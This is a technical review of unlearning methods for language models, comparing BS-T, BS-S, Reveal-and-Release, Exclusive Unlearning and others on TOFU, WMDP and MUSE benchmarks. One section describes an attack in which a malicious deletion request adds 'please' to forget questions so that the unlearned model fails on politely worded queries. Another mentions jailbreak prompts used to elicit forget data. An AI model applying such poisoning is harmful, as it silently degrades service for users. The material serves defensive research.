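| BS-S | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| BS-T | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
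| WGA | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| SimNPO | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| NPO | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| GradDiff | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

BS-S and RMU clearly outperform the other methods. BS-S scores closer to chance on biosecurity, while RMU retains slightly more general knowledge. MMLU questions also have four choices, so random guessing scores 0.25, and the original model scores 0.33 above that. BS-S loses 12% of that margin, BS-T 18%, RMU 9% and NPO 42%.

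An average over 57 subjects can also hide large losses in a few of them. If every subject counted equally and started at 0.58, the drop of 0.04 could come from eight subjects falling to 0.30 while the other 49 stayed the same. MMLU includes virology and computer security, which are permitted knowledge but close to what WMDP targets. Scores by subject would show whether BS-S lowered accuracy on these two.

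### MUSE and the meaning of a zero

The MUSE runs used Llama 2 7B. Lower is better for VerbMem and KnowMem, and higher is better for UtilPres.

| Method | News: VerbMem | News: KnowMem | News: UtilPres | Books: VerbMem | Books: KnowMem | Books: UtilPres |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.579 | 0.644 | 0.555 | 0.997 | 0.471 | 0.691 |
| Retrained model | 0.202 | 0.317 | 0.560 | 0.145 | 0.303 | 0.687 |
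| GradDiff | 0.325 | 0.348 | 0.460 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.004 |
| NPO | 0.291 | 0.329 | 0.465 | not listed | not listed | not listed |
| RMU | 0.386 | 0.509 | 0.496 | 0.039 | 0.006 | 0.008 |
| SimNPO | 0.461 | 0.604 | 0.501 | 0.220 | 0.301 | 0.601 |
| WGA | 0.371 | 0.573 | 0.478 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.252 |
| BS-T | 0.284 | 0.328 | 0.460 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.384 |
| BS-S | 0.271 | 0.325 | 0.477 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.385 |

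On the news articles, BS-S forgets the most and nearly matches the retrained model on KnowMem. In Li and colleagues' table, it keeps more retained knowledge than only two of the five earlier methods, NPO and GradDiff, although they write that it keeps more than most of them. RMU, SimNPO and WGA keep more than BS-S but forget much less. BS-T has the lowest UtilPres of all the methods, by a small margin.

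On the Harry Potter books, both BS-T and BS-S score 0.000 on VerbMem and KnowMem, which Li and colleagues present as complete forgetting. However, the retrained model scores 0.303 on KnowMem without having trained on the books. The fan encyclopedia in the retain set and whatever its pretraining covered can supply some answers, and some of its wrong answers share words with the right ones. Training on the books raised the KnowMem score from 0.303 to 0.471, and both methods then cut it to zero, so nearly two thirds of the reduction goes beyond what the books had added.

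The zero on VerbMem is even more telling. This score counts the words that the model's continuation shares with the original passage, in the same order. Any ordinary English continuation will share a few words such as "the" or "and", which is part of why the retrained model scores 0.145. To average 0.0000, the continuations must share almost no words with the originals, so the model was probably producing nothing, or text that no longer resembled normal English, when it saw a passage from the books. GradDiff has the same pair of zeros and a UtilPres of only 0.004, so a broken model can produce these zeros.

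BS-S did better but still lost 44% of the retained knowledge. Because the retain set covers the same stories as the books, it is also the most direct test of related knowledge that the model is allowed to keep. Suppressing everything about Harry Potter would lower all three scores.

SimNPO comes much closer to the retrained model than BS-S does. It differs from that model by 0.002 on KnowMem, 0.075 on VerbMem and 0.086 on UtilPres, while BS-S differs by 0.303, 0.145 and 0.302. Li and colleagues describe SimNPO's forgetting as far from complete because its scores are above zero, but judged by closeness to the retrained model, it is the best method in this table.

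Some of the damage may come from training too long. Li and colleagues saved a checkpoint after each of the ten epochs and chose one to report. An earlier checkpoint of BS-S might have been closer to the retrained model, but a selection rule that always prefers lower forget scores would not select it.

### Settings, samples and compute

Li and colleagues varied BS-T's settings on the 8B model with the 10% split of TOFU. BS-T reached its best aggregate score, 0.63, when the model's own predictions had a weight $\lambda$ of 0.2 and the forget target included the top $k=10$ tokens. The score dropped sharply for larger or smaller $\lambda$, but changing $k$ between 5 and 50 made little difference. The one-token calculation predicts this small effect of $k$, because a confident model gives nearly all its probability to the few most likely tokens.

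For BS-S, the best weight on the sampled answers was 0.6, and the score again varied strongly with this weight. Increasing the number of samples per prompt from one to three helped noticeably, and further samples added little. Li and colleagues used four samples. They name ten as the best setting, with a score of 0.65, but also report that more than five do not fit in the memory of one 80-gigabyte GPU. They may have run ten samples on several GPUs, or the ten may be a misprint.

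Li and colleagues also ran BS-S with four unlearning losses on the same split and model. The table compares the scores for each loss with and without the sampled answers, to show how much the samples contribute.

| Loss | Aggregate without samples | Aggregate with samples | Utility without samples | Utility with samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
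| NPO | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| WGA | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| BS-T | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Adding samples raises the aggregate by 0.00 to 0.02. NPO gains nothing and loses a little Utility, although the paper describes the improvement as consistent. Most of the difference between GradDiff and BS-S comes from replacing gradient ascent with the BS-T loss, which raises the aggregate by 0.13. Samples help more on the smaller splits, where BS-S leads BS-T by 0.02 to 0.05. This is plausibly because a small forget set contains few wordings, so each sampled answer adds more new ones.

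BS-S uses a lot of compute and memory for a gain of this size. With four samples, every update generates four answers per forget question, token by token, and then trains on five answers instead of one. Memory use grows in proportion to the number of samples. On the 1B model, BS-T took about as long per epoch as RMU and WGA, while BS-S was slower.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that both methods are sensitive to their settings, especially $\lambda$, and typically need retuning for each dataset and model. They also say that BS-S lacks a theoretical treatment comparable to the one for BS-T.

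### A second set of results for BS-T

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested BS-T again in *UnlearningSoup* as one of seven existing methods. Two of them also worked on the original study, so the test is only partly independent. The team rebuilt BS-T from its published description because they knew of no public code, although Li and colleagues say their code is part of OpenUnlearning, a shared collection of unlearning methods.

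The losses are similar in size to those in the original study:

| Test | Original model | BS-T | Loss | Loss in the study by Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, MMLU accuracy | 0.585 | 0.526 | 10% | 10% |
| MUSE news, UtilPres | 0.543 | 0.439 | 19% | 17% |
| MUSE books, UtilPres | 0.670 | 0.465 | 31% | 44% |

BS-T also reduced the combined forget score on the books to zero in a different 7B model. On WMDP, the combined accuracy on the two hazardous subjects fell from 0.528 to 0.266.

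BS-T's results relative to other methods changed much more between the two studies. On the news articles, BS-T went from the lowest UtilPres in the first study to the highest in the second, where the next best method, SimNPO, scored 0.366. On the books, its lead over the next best method that also reached zero shrank from 0.13 to less than 0.01. GradDiff rose from 0.004 to 0.286 on the same test. These differences support Yang and colleagues' argument that unlearning results depend heavily on settings that don't carry over between models and datasets.

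Their results are also evidence about why BS-T works. The printed loss is almost the same as GradDiff with a weaker forget term, so BS-T's advantage might have come from something in the original code that the paper didn't mention. But a version rebuilt from the description still beat GradDiff run with several forget weights, by 0.526 to 0.444 on MMLU at similar levels of forgetting. This makes undocumented code a less likely explanation, though the shared authors may have known details that the paper left out. The small part of the gradient that comes from the alternatives may matter more in a full model than the one-token calculation suggests.

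On the 10% split of TOFU, BS-T had the highest combined score for forgetting and retention among the seven existing methods on all six models tested. Yang and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate the answers for fluency, relevance, hallucination and correctness, and BS-T scored a combined 7.7 out of 10 with the 1B model. That score is hard to reconcile with BS-T's four published answers from the first study. GPT-4o was instructed to give relevance scores above 3 only to refusals, and a combined 7.7 requires an average relevance of at least 4.5 even if all the other scores are perfect. None of the four answers is a refusal, and they mostly invent facts, such as "the Taiwanese dialect". Either the two BS-T models behaved very differently or GPT-4o didn't follow its instructions.

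*UnlearningSoup* itself is a way to reduce damage after training. Its EfficientSoup method averages the weights of the original model and two unlearned ones, and searches for the best proportions:

$$\theta_{\text{mix}} = t\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + (1-t)\,\theta_o$$

It first mixes the original model with the better of the two unlearned models, then mixes the result with the other. With BS-T, this raised UtilPres from 0.465 to 0.509 on the books and from 0.439 to 0.487 on the news articles, and MMLU from 0.526 to 0.541. Forgetting didn't get worse on any of these benchmarks, so some of BS-T's damage wasn't needed for the forgetting they measure. The mixed model still had 24% less retained knowledge on the books than the original.

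BS-T took little compute in these experiments. Seven tuning runs with the 8B model on TOFU took 5.0 GPU-hours, compared with 4.8 for GradDiff and 8.4 for NPO. Yang and colleagues did not run BS-S, and no other group appears to have published results for it by December 2026.

### Ordinary words that trigger forgetting

An unlearned model can keep its scores on standard questions and still fail when a user words a question differently. *Keeping an Eye on LLM Unlearning* (Ren, Dai and colleagues, 2025) traced one such failure to ordinary words in the forget set.

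Gradient ascent on the sentence "The author of Watermelon on the Moon was born in 1988" lowers the probability of every word given the words before it. The only context for "Watermelon" is "The author of", so the update links these harmless words to the unlearned behaviour. Later in the sentence, the model's internal representation mixes the title with the ordinary words around it, and the loss doesn't distinguish between them. The same ordinary words can then trigger the unlearned behaviour in unrelated questions.

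To test this, Ren and colleagues acted as a malicious user who asks a company to delete some data. They added "please" to about a third of the TOFU forget questions, for example by putting "Please tell me" before the question. The added words made up about 2% of the tokens. They then unlearned the data and tested the models on questions about retained authors, real authors and general facts, with and without "please". The scores below are for Llama 3.1 8B on the 10% split and measure how much of the correct answer the model reproduces.

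| Method | Forget set contains added "please" | Normal questions | Questions with "please" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | no | 0.940 | 0.926 |
| GradDiff | no | 0.702 | 0.683 |
| GradDiff | yes | 0.752 | 0.160 |
| NPO | no | 0.734 | 0.732 |
| NPO | yes | 0.765 | 0.217 |
| Training to reply "I don't know" | no | 0.549 | 0.496 |
| Training to reply "I don't know" | yes | 0.574 | 0.164 |

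After the attack, a politely worded question was enough to make the model fail. Scores on normal questions rose slightly, so a standard benchmark would not have shown the damage. With Mistral 7B and NPO, the score on questions containing "please" fell to 0.012.

Their remedy adds training examples that put a forget question and a retain question in the same prompt, with only the answer to the retain question as the target. The model learns to answer normally even when the prompt contains words from the forget set. For GradDiff, this raised the score with "please" from 0.160 to 0.684, but the forget score also rose from 0.008 to 0.199, meaning the model reproduced more of the forgotten answers.

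Ren and colleagues did not test BS-T or BS-S, but the mechanism applies to both. BS-S could spread the effect further, because its sampled answers contain ordinary words that the listed answers don't. When Zhai and colleagues marked the TOFU answers for PALU, only about a quarter of the tokens carried the secret. If the answers are of equal length, about 75% of the loss falls on other words, with or without BS-S's samples, as long as the samples still contain the secret. If training has removed the secret from the samples, all their words are ordinary, and with a weight of 0.6 on the samples, the share of the loss on ordinary words rises to $0.4 \times 0.75 + 0.6 = 0.90$.

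The retain loss can protect these words only if they also occur in the retain set. Sampled answers may contain words and phrases that are rare there, particularly after the targets have drifted. But varied samples make it less likely that a single word becomes a strong trigger, as "please" did through repetition.

The benchmark scores show no sign of extra spillover from the samples. BS-S retains slightly more than BS-T on every retention score for the 10% split of TOFU, and on WMDP and MUSE. But the attacked models also appeared undamaged on normal questions like these. A better test would put words that are common in the samples but rare in the retain set into retained questions, then compare the scores of BS-T and BS-S.

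### Untested risks and abilities

Li and colleagues don't report whether the forgetting withstands attempts to recover the content or whether it lasts through later updates, which are two of the six kinds of evidence that Xu and colleagues distinguish in their survey of unlearning. Li and colleagues describe unlearning as harder to circumvent than filters or instructions in the prompt, but they don't test BS-T or BS-S against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions.

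They don't test relearning either, which would mean briefly training the unlearned model on the forgotten data, or on related data, and measuring how quickly the content returns. Yang and colleagues run this test with a single epoch on the forget set, and their TOFU graphs show the results for GradDiff, WGA and LUNAR. LUNAR steers the model's activations towards those produced by questions it cannot answer.

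Li and colleagues also leave privacy leakage out of their aggregate score on TOFU and don't report PrivLeak on MUSE. This is a serious gap given the scores of zero on MUSE's books, because forgetting too much can also reveal that something was deleted.

The retention tests also cover few abilities. They consist of short questions about authors, news, stories and facts, and MMLU's multiple-choice questions. They include no essays, summaries, code or long conversations, where garbled grammar or a reduced vocabulary would matter most.

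Broader tests can find much more damage. In *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) generated questions at varying distances from the unlearned content. In the worst case, unlearned models gave irrelevant or nonsensical replies to 98.7% of the test questions, all of which the original model could answer. Their method searches for failures, so this figure is weak evidence of how often an ordinary user would meet one. It does show that a model can score well on benchmarks and still have large gaps in the knowledge it was allowed to keep.

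*PreUnlearn* (2026) aims to predict such damage before unlearning starts. It trains a predictor on features of the forget set, a set of other texts and the original model, with no access to gradients or to the unlearned model. The quantity it predicts compares how much worse the model becomes at predicting the two sets:

$$\rho = \frac{\log P'_e - \log P_e}{\log P'_f - \log P_f}$$

Here $P$ is the model's perplexity before unlearning and $P'$ its perplexity afterwards, on the forget set ($f$) or the other set ($e$). A ratio near 0 means the damage is confined to the forget set, 1 means it is equal on both sets, and a value above 1 means it is greater on the other set. If perplexity rises a hundredfold on the forget set and doubles on the other set, $\rho$ is about 0.15.

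The ratio would need careful interpretation for methods that forget too much. If perplexity rises a millionfold on the forget set and tenfold on the other set, $\rho$ is about 0.17, almost the same as before, although the other set is damaged far more. A method that goes well past the retrained model on the forget set, as BS-S did on the Harry Potter books, can look selective by this measure while destroying much of what the model should keep.

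## Prompting the model for its own forget data: Reveal-and-Release

BS-S samples answers to a given list of questions, but such a list isn't always available. A company may not be allowed to keep the private records it has to erase, or a developer may want to remove a whole skill. In *Reveal and Release*, Xie, Teng and colleagues (2025) instead prompt the model to generate text that reveals what it has learned about the target, and use this text as the forget set. They train a small add-on module on it, then subtract that module from the model's weights.

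### Searching for prompts

The search tries out many soft prompts, which are lists of numbers that take the place of words in a model's input. Each one yields an instruction, and the search runs as follows:

1. An algorithm called NeuralUCB picks the next soft prompt. It uses a small neural network to predict each prompt's score, and favours prompts with a high or an uncertain prediction.
2. The model follows the resulting instruction on inputs from an existing dataset, such as the openings of toxic comments.
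3. The responses get a score for relevance and diversity, and the network learns from it.
4. After a number of trials, the responses to the best instruction join the forget set. The search then starts again, and now rewards text that differs from what the set already contains.

Relevance needs a separate measure for each target. The measure for toxicity is an automatic toxicity score, and for coding it is the share of generated programs that pass their tests.

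Diversity is the Vendi score. To compute it for $n$ texts, one turns each text into a vector, puts all pairwise similarities into a matrix $K$ with ones on the diagonal, and takes the eigenvalues $\kappa_1,\dots,\kappa_n$ of $K/n$, which add up to one. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

$$v = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\kappa_i\log\kappa_i\Big)$$

It works like a count of the different texts in the set. A set of identical texts scores 1, and a set of $n$ texts with nothing in common scores $n$. Two texts with a similarity of 0.8 have eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1, so they count as 1.38 texts.

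A weighted harmonic mean combines the diversity $v$ with the relevance $r$:

$$\text{score} = \left(\frac{\alpha}{v}+\frac{1-\alpha}{r}\right)^{-1}$$

Relevance and diversity are measured on very different scales, and the published algorithm doesn't rescale them. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, relevance is 0.5 and the set counts as 50 different texts, the score is 0.990. Doubling the diversity to 100 raises the score only to 0.995, while raising the relevance from 0.5 to 0.6 raises it to 1.19. Unless $\alpha$ is close to 1, the search therefore optimises almost entirely for relevance.

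The winning instructions for toxicity look like the product of such a search. All three ask for "a response that is toxic and insulting" and differ only slightly in the words before it. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions are not always ideal.

Most of the variety must then come from the inputs. The toxicity set has 89,497 responses to prompts from the public collections RealToxicityPrompts and CivilComments. The coding set has 1,009 programs that the model wrote for problems from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises whose training data has 374 reference solutions. For entity recognition, Xie and colleagues skipped the search and asked the model to extract names from existing passages. So the method replaces the answers in an external forget set, but somebody still has to supply the prompts. Using it on a private person's data would also require a relevance measure that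 recognises the private facts.

### Subtracting what the module has learned

The add-on modules use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the model's weights and learns a small change to them. For each weight matrix, this change is the product of two much thinner matrices. Xie and colleagues train a forget module in the ordinary way, to imitate the generated text, and then subtract a multiple of it from the weights. After this first subtraction, each round adds a module trained on retain data and subtracts a new forget module. After $t$ rounds the weights are

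$$\Phi^{(t)} = \Phi_0 - \mu_0\,\Delta\Phi^{(0)}_{\text{forget}} + \sum_{i=1}^{t}\left(\lambda_i\,\Delta\Phi^{(i)}_{\text{retain}} - \mu_i\,\Delta\Phi^{(i)}_{\text{forget}}\right)$$

where $\Phi_0$ stands for the original weights, and $\mu_i$ and $\lambda_i$ set how much of each module to subtract or add.

Training the module to imitate the unwanted text avoids the runaway loss of gradient ascent and leaves the size of the subtraction as a separate choice. But training shows only that adding the module makes the model better at producing that text. Subtracting several times the module moves the weights far in the opposite direction, which could affect the model's other abilities unpredictably.

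The forget module also needs text that differs from the model's ordinary output, since training on plain samples has no effect on average. For toxicity, an instruction to be insulting can produce such text, but the training examples must leave the instruction out. In entity recognition, the model trains on answers it would have given anyway, so the module can do little more than make it more confident in them. This may partly explain why the first subtraction weight for that task was as high as 5.

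Two rules guide the choice of weights. A subtraction should either remove at least 90% of the unwanted behaviour present at the start of the round, or reduce the forget score by more than it reduces utility. An addition should bring utility to at least 95% of its value at the start of the round.

The 95% rule is much weaker than it sounds because each round starts just after a subtraction, when utility has already dropped. Adding nothing would therefore satisfy the rule. Another subtraction then follows the addition. In the coding experiment, the score for retained maths ability fell from 0.744 to 0.596 after the first subtraction, rose to 0.682 after the addition and ended at 0.651. That is an overall loss of one eighth, even though the rule held throughout.

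The alternative condition for subtraction compares changes that aren't directly comparable. For toxicity, the last subtraction lowered the toxicity score by 0.16 and raised perplexity by 0.69. Xie and colleagues say that choosing the weights still takes manual evaluation and several runs of trial and error. A poor choice doesn't necessarily prevent unlearning, though. When they aimed to remove 60% of the coding ability per round instead of 90%, they reached a similar result after more rounds.

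### Toxicity and coding

The main experiments use Llama 3 8B Instruct. In the toxicity test, the model continued each prompt 25 times, and the Perspective API, an automatic scorer, rated the continuations. On the challenging prompts, the toxicity score fell from 0.731 to 0.305, while perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 7.21 to 7.55. Subtracting a module trained on external data gave a toxicity score of 0.448 and a perplexity of 10.41.

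Ext-Sub, a method that tries to subtract only the harmful part of a module, came closer, with a toxicity score of 0.445 and a perplexity of 7.86. On the easier prompts it did slightly better than Reveal-and-Release, at 0.174 against 0.184. The challenging test set seems small. All its reported toxicity rates are multiples of 1/104, which suggests 104 prompts. If so, 38 of them counted as toxic before unlearning, 5 after Reveal-and-Release and 8 after Ext-Sub.

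Perplexity on Wikipedia text is the only retention measure in this experiment. It can detect broken grammar, but it can't show whether the model can still explain why a comment is insulting or help moderate a forum.

For coding, the score is the share of MBPP problems the model solves on the first attempt. The retained ability is school mathematics, measured on GSM8K, a set of word problems.

| Method | MBPP (lower is better) | GSM8K (higher is better) |
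|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.693 | 0.744 |
| RMU | 0.206 | 0.746 |
| Ext-Sub | 0.066 | 0.553 |
| External data, one subtraction | 0.019 | 0.652 |
| Generated data, one subtraction | 0.053 | 0.596 |
| Reveal-and-Release, all steps | 0.003 | 0.651 |

The model can no longer solve these exercises. Xie and colleagues call its maths score comparable to that of the best baseline, but RMU kept all of the maths ability while removing most of the coding ability. The retain modules were also trained on GSM8K's training problems, so the test measures the one ability that training directly supported. With Mistral 7B, the maths score rose from 0.376 to 0.441. A harder test would measure an ability the modules were not trained on, such as translation or summarising.

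### Entity recognition and the return of the forgotten skill

In the third task, the model should stop recognising names of people in a text but still recognise organisations, concepts, locations and dates. Performance is measured by F1, which combines the share of names the model finds with the share of its answers that are correct. The table shows F1 at all seven steps.

| Step | Weight | People (should fall) | Average of the four retained types |
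|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | | 0.537 | 0.464 |
| Subtract forget module | 5 | 0.247 | 0.280 |
| Add retain module | 0.3 | 0.478 | 0.454 |
| Subtract forget module | 0.4 | 0.179 | 0.311 |
| Add retain module | 0.3 | 0.318 | 0.404 |
| Subtract forget module | 0.3 | 0.031 | 0.203 |
| Add retain module | 1.0 | 0.321 | 0.513 |
| Subtract forget module | 0.1 | 0.143 | 0.493 |

The final model does well on these scores. It keeps about a quarter of its ability to recognise people, beats the original on three of the four retained types, and is slightly worse on dates.

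The intermediate steps are less reassuring. Every retain module restored some of the ability to recognise people, although its training data covered only the other four types. After the third subtraction, the score for this ability was only 0.031, but one retain module raised it to 0.321. The same happened on a smaller scale with toxicity and with coding, where training on mathematics doubled the MBPP score from 0.053 to 0.106. The unlearning looks much more like suppression than removal. Fine-tuning the final model on locations and dates would probably also restore some of its ability to recognise people's names.

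Xie and colleagues had reason to expect less interference, because the forget and retain modules change the weights in largely different directions. The average similarity between the modules' main directions was 0.04 to 0.05, on a scale the paper gives as 0 to 1. (With the eight directions they used, their formula can't exceed 0.35, but the values are still low.) Forcing the modules further apart didn't help. Evidently, changes that barely overlap in the weights can still affect the same behaviour.

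### Better data or a better procedure?

Reveal-and-Release differs from plain subtraction in its data and its repeated steps. An ablation on toxicity partly separates the effects of these two differences. Xie and colleagues trained modules on different data, subtracted each module once, and chose the subtraction weights so that toxicity came out about equal.

| Forget data | Procedure | Perplexity | Toxicity, challenging prompts |
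|---|---|---|---|
| External | one subtraction | 10.40 | 0.325 |
| Generated from CivilComments prompts | one subtraction | 9.62 | 0.338 |
| Generated from RealToxicityPrompts | one subtraction | 7.81 | 0.342 |
| Generated from RealToxicityPrompts | all steps | 7.55 | 0.305 |

Perplexity falls by 2.85 from the external data to the full method, and 2.59 of that drop comes with the change of data. But the two generated sets differ by 1.81, more than the CivilComments set differs from the external data. The choice of prompts mattered at least as much as who wrote the responses, and the better prompts came from the same collection as the test. The main results list the external module at nearly the same perplexity but with a different toxicity score, 0.448, and this mismatch is unexplained. If that figure is correct, the generated data did better on both measures.

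In entity recognition, by contrast, about four fifths of the total gain came from the later steps. After one subtraction, with equal forgetting, the model retained an average F1 of 0.280 with generated data and 0.228 with external data. The later steps raised the 0.280 to 0.493. In coding, one subtraction with generated data did worse on both scores than one with external data, though the weights may not have been equally well chosen, and the later steps made up the difference.

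Nobody ran the full procedure on external data. The retain modules repair a lot of damage, so they might also repair much of the damage from external data. The experiments therefore support repeated retain training more firmly than the use of self-generated text.

### The model's own biography of Stephen King

Self-written forget sets predate Reveal-and-Release. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) built *RWKU*, a benchmark in which the task is to make a model forget one of 200 famous people, with no forget or retain data provided. They told the model that it knew the person very well, asked it for a short biography, and used several such biographies as the forget set. For comparison, they also ran gradient ascent on the person's Wikipedia text.

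| Model | Forget text | Facts about the person (lower is better) | Related facts to keep (higher is better) | Loss on original passages (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | none | 79.6 | 90.7 | 227 |
| Llama 3 8B | own biographies | 41.9 | 79.0 | 259 |
| Llama 3 8B | Wikipedia | 41.4 | 68.1 | 1,641 |
| Phi-3 Mini | none | 51.8 | 58.3 | 206 |
| Phi-3 Mini | own biographies | 21.6 | 50.2 | 295 |
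| Phi-3 Mini | Wikipedia | 42.2 | 54.6 | 642 |

For Llama 3, the biographies removed as many facts as Wikipedia did and left more of the related knowledge intact. The last column is the weak point. After training against its own biographies, the model still found the original passages almost as predictable as before, so an outsider could probably tell that it had read them. (Part of the large rise with Wikipedia text is general damage, since the loss on unrelated passages also more than tripled.)

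Biographies written by the model itself contain mistakes and padding. Llama 3's biography of Stephen King opens with "That game is afoot!" and dates the novel *Carrie* to 1973, while Wikipedia gives 1974. Gradient ascent lowers the probability of all of this text. Suppressing "1973" might make "1974" more likely through the squeezing effect.

### Facts that the prompts miss

Changes in wording seem to matter little when the content stays the same. In *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) damaged forget data by hiding 30% of the tokens, having a model rewrite the text, or having it rewritten with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies machine-written text. RMU lowered Zephyr 7B's accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions from 0.639 to 0.323 with clean data and to between 0.313 and 0.338 with damaged data. Damaging the data hardly changed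 MMLU accuracy either.

Forgetting weakened when more than 30% of the tokens were missing or the watermark was strong. On the Harry Potter books, unlearning with NPO lowered retained knowledge from 66.9 to 57.2 when it used the clean text and to 50.7 when it used the rewritten text.

But their rewrites started from the original documents and kept about 95% of the important terms. A model prompted for its own forget data works without those documents, and anything it omits will be missing from the forget set.

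Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, measured what happens to facts omitted from the forget data. They taught a model ten facts about each of 20 invented TOFU authors, then ran gradient ascent on five of the ten. The average probability of those five fell from 0.995 to 0.312. The other five facts about the same authors fell to 0.624, and facts about different authors fell to 0.658. Unlearning half of the facts about an author therefore reduced the probability of the other half only slightly more than that of facts about other authors.

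They then added five facts per author that the model had never learned. The listed facts fell slightly further, to 0.292, but facts about other authors fell to 0.412. Gradient ascent pushes hardest on tokens that are already unlikely, so a forget set full of unknown facts is especially damaging to a model. Generated forget sets contain many such facts. Kim and colleagues found that the model had never learned 91% of the items in a set made by simply asking for facts, and 68% of those in a set made with the RWKU procedure.

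Their own method, CONFS, prompts the model for information about a person, splits the answer into single facts, and adds follow-up questions, such as when a book it mentioned was published. It then asks about each fact several times and drops those with inconsistent answers. This cut the share of never-learned items to 54%. CONFS and the RWKU procedure suppressed the forget answers about equally with gradient ascent on TOFU, but the probability of retained answers fell from 0.99 to 0.62 with CONFS and to 0.37 with the RWKU procedure. The consistency check can't catch false answers that the model gives consistently, and Kim and colleagues keep these because the model would also give them to users.

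*From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) follows links in a similar way. It asks the model for entities connected to the target, then for entities connected to those, and turns the results into questions and answers.

A forget set written by another model may work better than one a model writes for itself. In *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had three models write textbooks on biosecurity, then used each textbook to make two of those models unlearn the subject. They used representation rerouting, which alters a model's internal activations on the forget text. The table shows WMDP biosecurity accuracy after unlearning, where lower is better.

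| Unlearned model | Before | Text by GPT-4o-mini | Text by Mistral 7B | Text by Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.675 | 0.318 | 0.272 | 0.494 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.710 | 0.377 | 0.447 | 0.531 |

Mistral did best with its own text, but Llama 3's text was the worst choice for both models. A close match with the model's own knowledge therefore does not seem to be decisive. Llama 3's text did the least damage to Llama 3's general abilities, but damage is easier to avoid when little has been unlearned. Perhaps the text left out the dangerous details that the test covers.

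Stronger prompting may elicit information that a model would not normally output. In *From Domains to Instances*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) describe BiForget, which prompts the model to list topics in a subject and write about each one, then adds jailbreak prompts. With RMU as the unlearning method, Llama 3's own text reduced its biosecurity accuracy from 71% to 27%, slightly below the 28% reached with the experts' forget set, and MMLU accuracy was higher than with the experts' set. On cybersecurity, the model's own text worked less well, leaving accuracy at 29% compared with 26% for the experts' set. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the model's weaker knowledge of the subject.

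BiForget stops generating text about its topics when new text no longer makes the set more diverse. This is a sensible way to save compute, but it shows only that these prompts no longer produce anything new. A different prompt might still elicit a fact that none of these did.

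## Treating the model's general output as forget data: Exclusive Unlearning

A forget set can miss something whether people or the model wrote it. *Exclusive Unlearning* (Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026) therefore specifies only what the model should keep. The method uses the model's freely generated text as forget data, while training the model normally on one subject, such as medicine. The medical models almost never complied with harmful requests, even when these were worded as jailbreaks. They also lost nearly all their ability to solve school maths problems, and losses of this kind are part of the design.

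### Why list what to keep?

*What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha and Allouah, 2026) shows how hard it is to turn a removal request into a forget set. A songwriter who wants a model to stop reproducing a song may not know which documents, quotations and near-copies in a trillion-token corpus taught the model the song. Unlearning with forget sets built by searching for such text did not selectively remove the requested works. Even with a forget set chosen using knowledge of the test, unlearning suppressed songs and books that nobody had asked to remove.

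*Deep Forgetting and Unlearning for Safely Scoped LLMs*, a 2023 research agenda, proposes the reverse, which it calls passive or whitelist scoping. It argues that in high-stakes settings, a model should have only the knowledge its application needs. The main reason is to prevent failures that nobody foresees. A developer can't list a misuse that nobody has thought of, but a model with no abilities outside its job also lacks the ones that misuse would require.

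Listing what to keep can be just as hard. *SHRED* (2026) notes that an ideal retain set is often unavailable and presents a method that doesn't need one. Sasaki and colleagues recommend their own method only for models with a clearly defined job, such as medical or teaching assistants.

### Free writing and a uniform target

The forget data come from a chat model:

1. The model receives the opening of its chat format, up to the point where a user's message would begin, and writes 64 tokens of a message.
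2. It then receives the marker that opens the reply, and writes 128 tokens of an answer.
3. At each position it samples from its 100 most likely tokens (top-k sampling with $k=100$), at a temperature of 2.0.
4. This continues until there are 40,000 texts. Training uses four of them per update, for 10,000 updates.

Sasaki and colleagues define the forget loss as the average log-probability of the model's own text, and combine it with ordinary training on the retain set $D_r$:

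$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\pi_\theta(x)\right] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_r}\left[-\log\pi_\theta(x)\right]$$

As with BS-S, minimising the average log-probability of the model's own text maximises entropy, which pushes every prediction towards the uniform distribution. But plain gradient ascent on text sampled at a temperature of 1 has no effect on average, and at a temperature of 2 it pushes predictions away from uniform.

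佐々木, 中山 and colleagues (2026), in *排他的逆学習*, the same team's earlier paper in Japanese, give a loss that does push predictions towards uniformity:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_{\theta_o}}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(-\frac{1}{V}\sum_{v}\log\pi_\theta(v\mid x^{<t})\Big)\right]$$

Here $T$ is the length of the text and $V$ the size of the vocabulary. If training can adjust each logit separately, one step changes the logit of token $v$ by $\eta(1/V-p_v)$. With the five token probabilities used earlier (0.60, 0.25, 0.10, 0.03 and 0.02), the changes are −0.40, −0.05, +0.10, +0.17 and +0.18, each times $\eta$. The second token's logit already falls on the first step, whereas under gradient ascent it rises. The loss also has a minimum, which it reaches when all tokens are equally likely.

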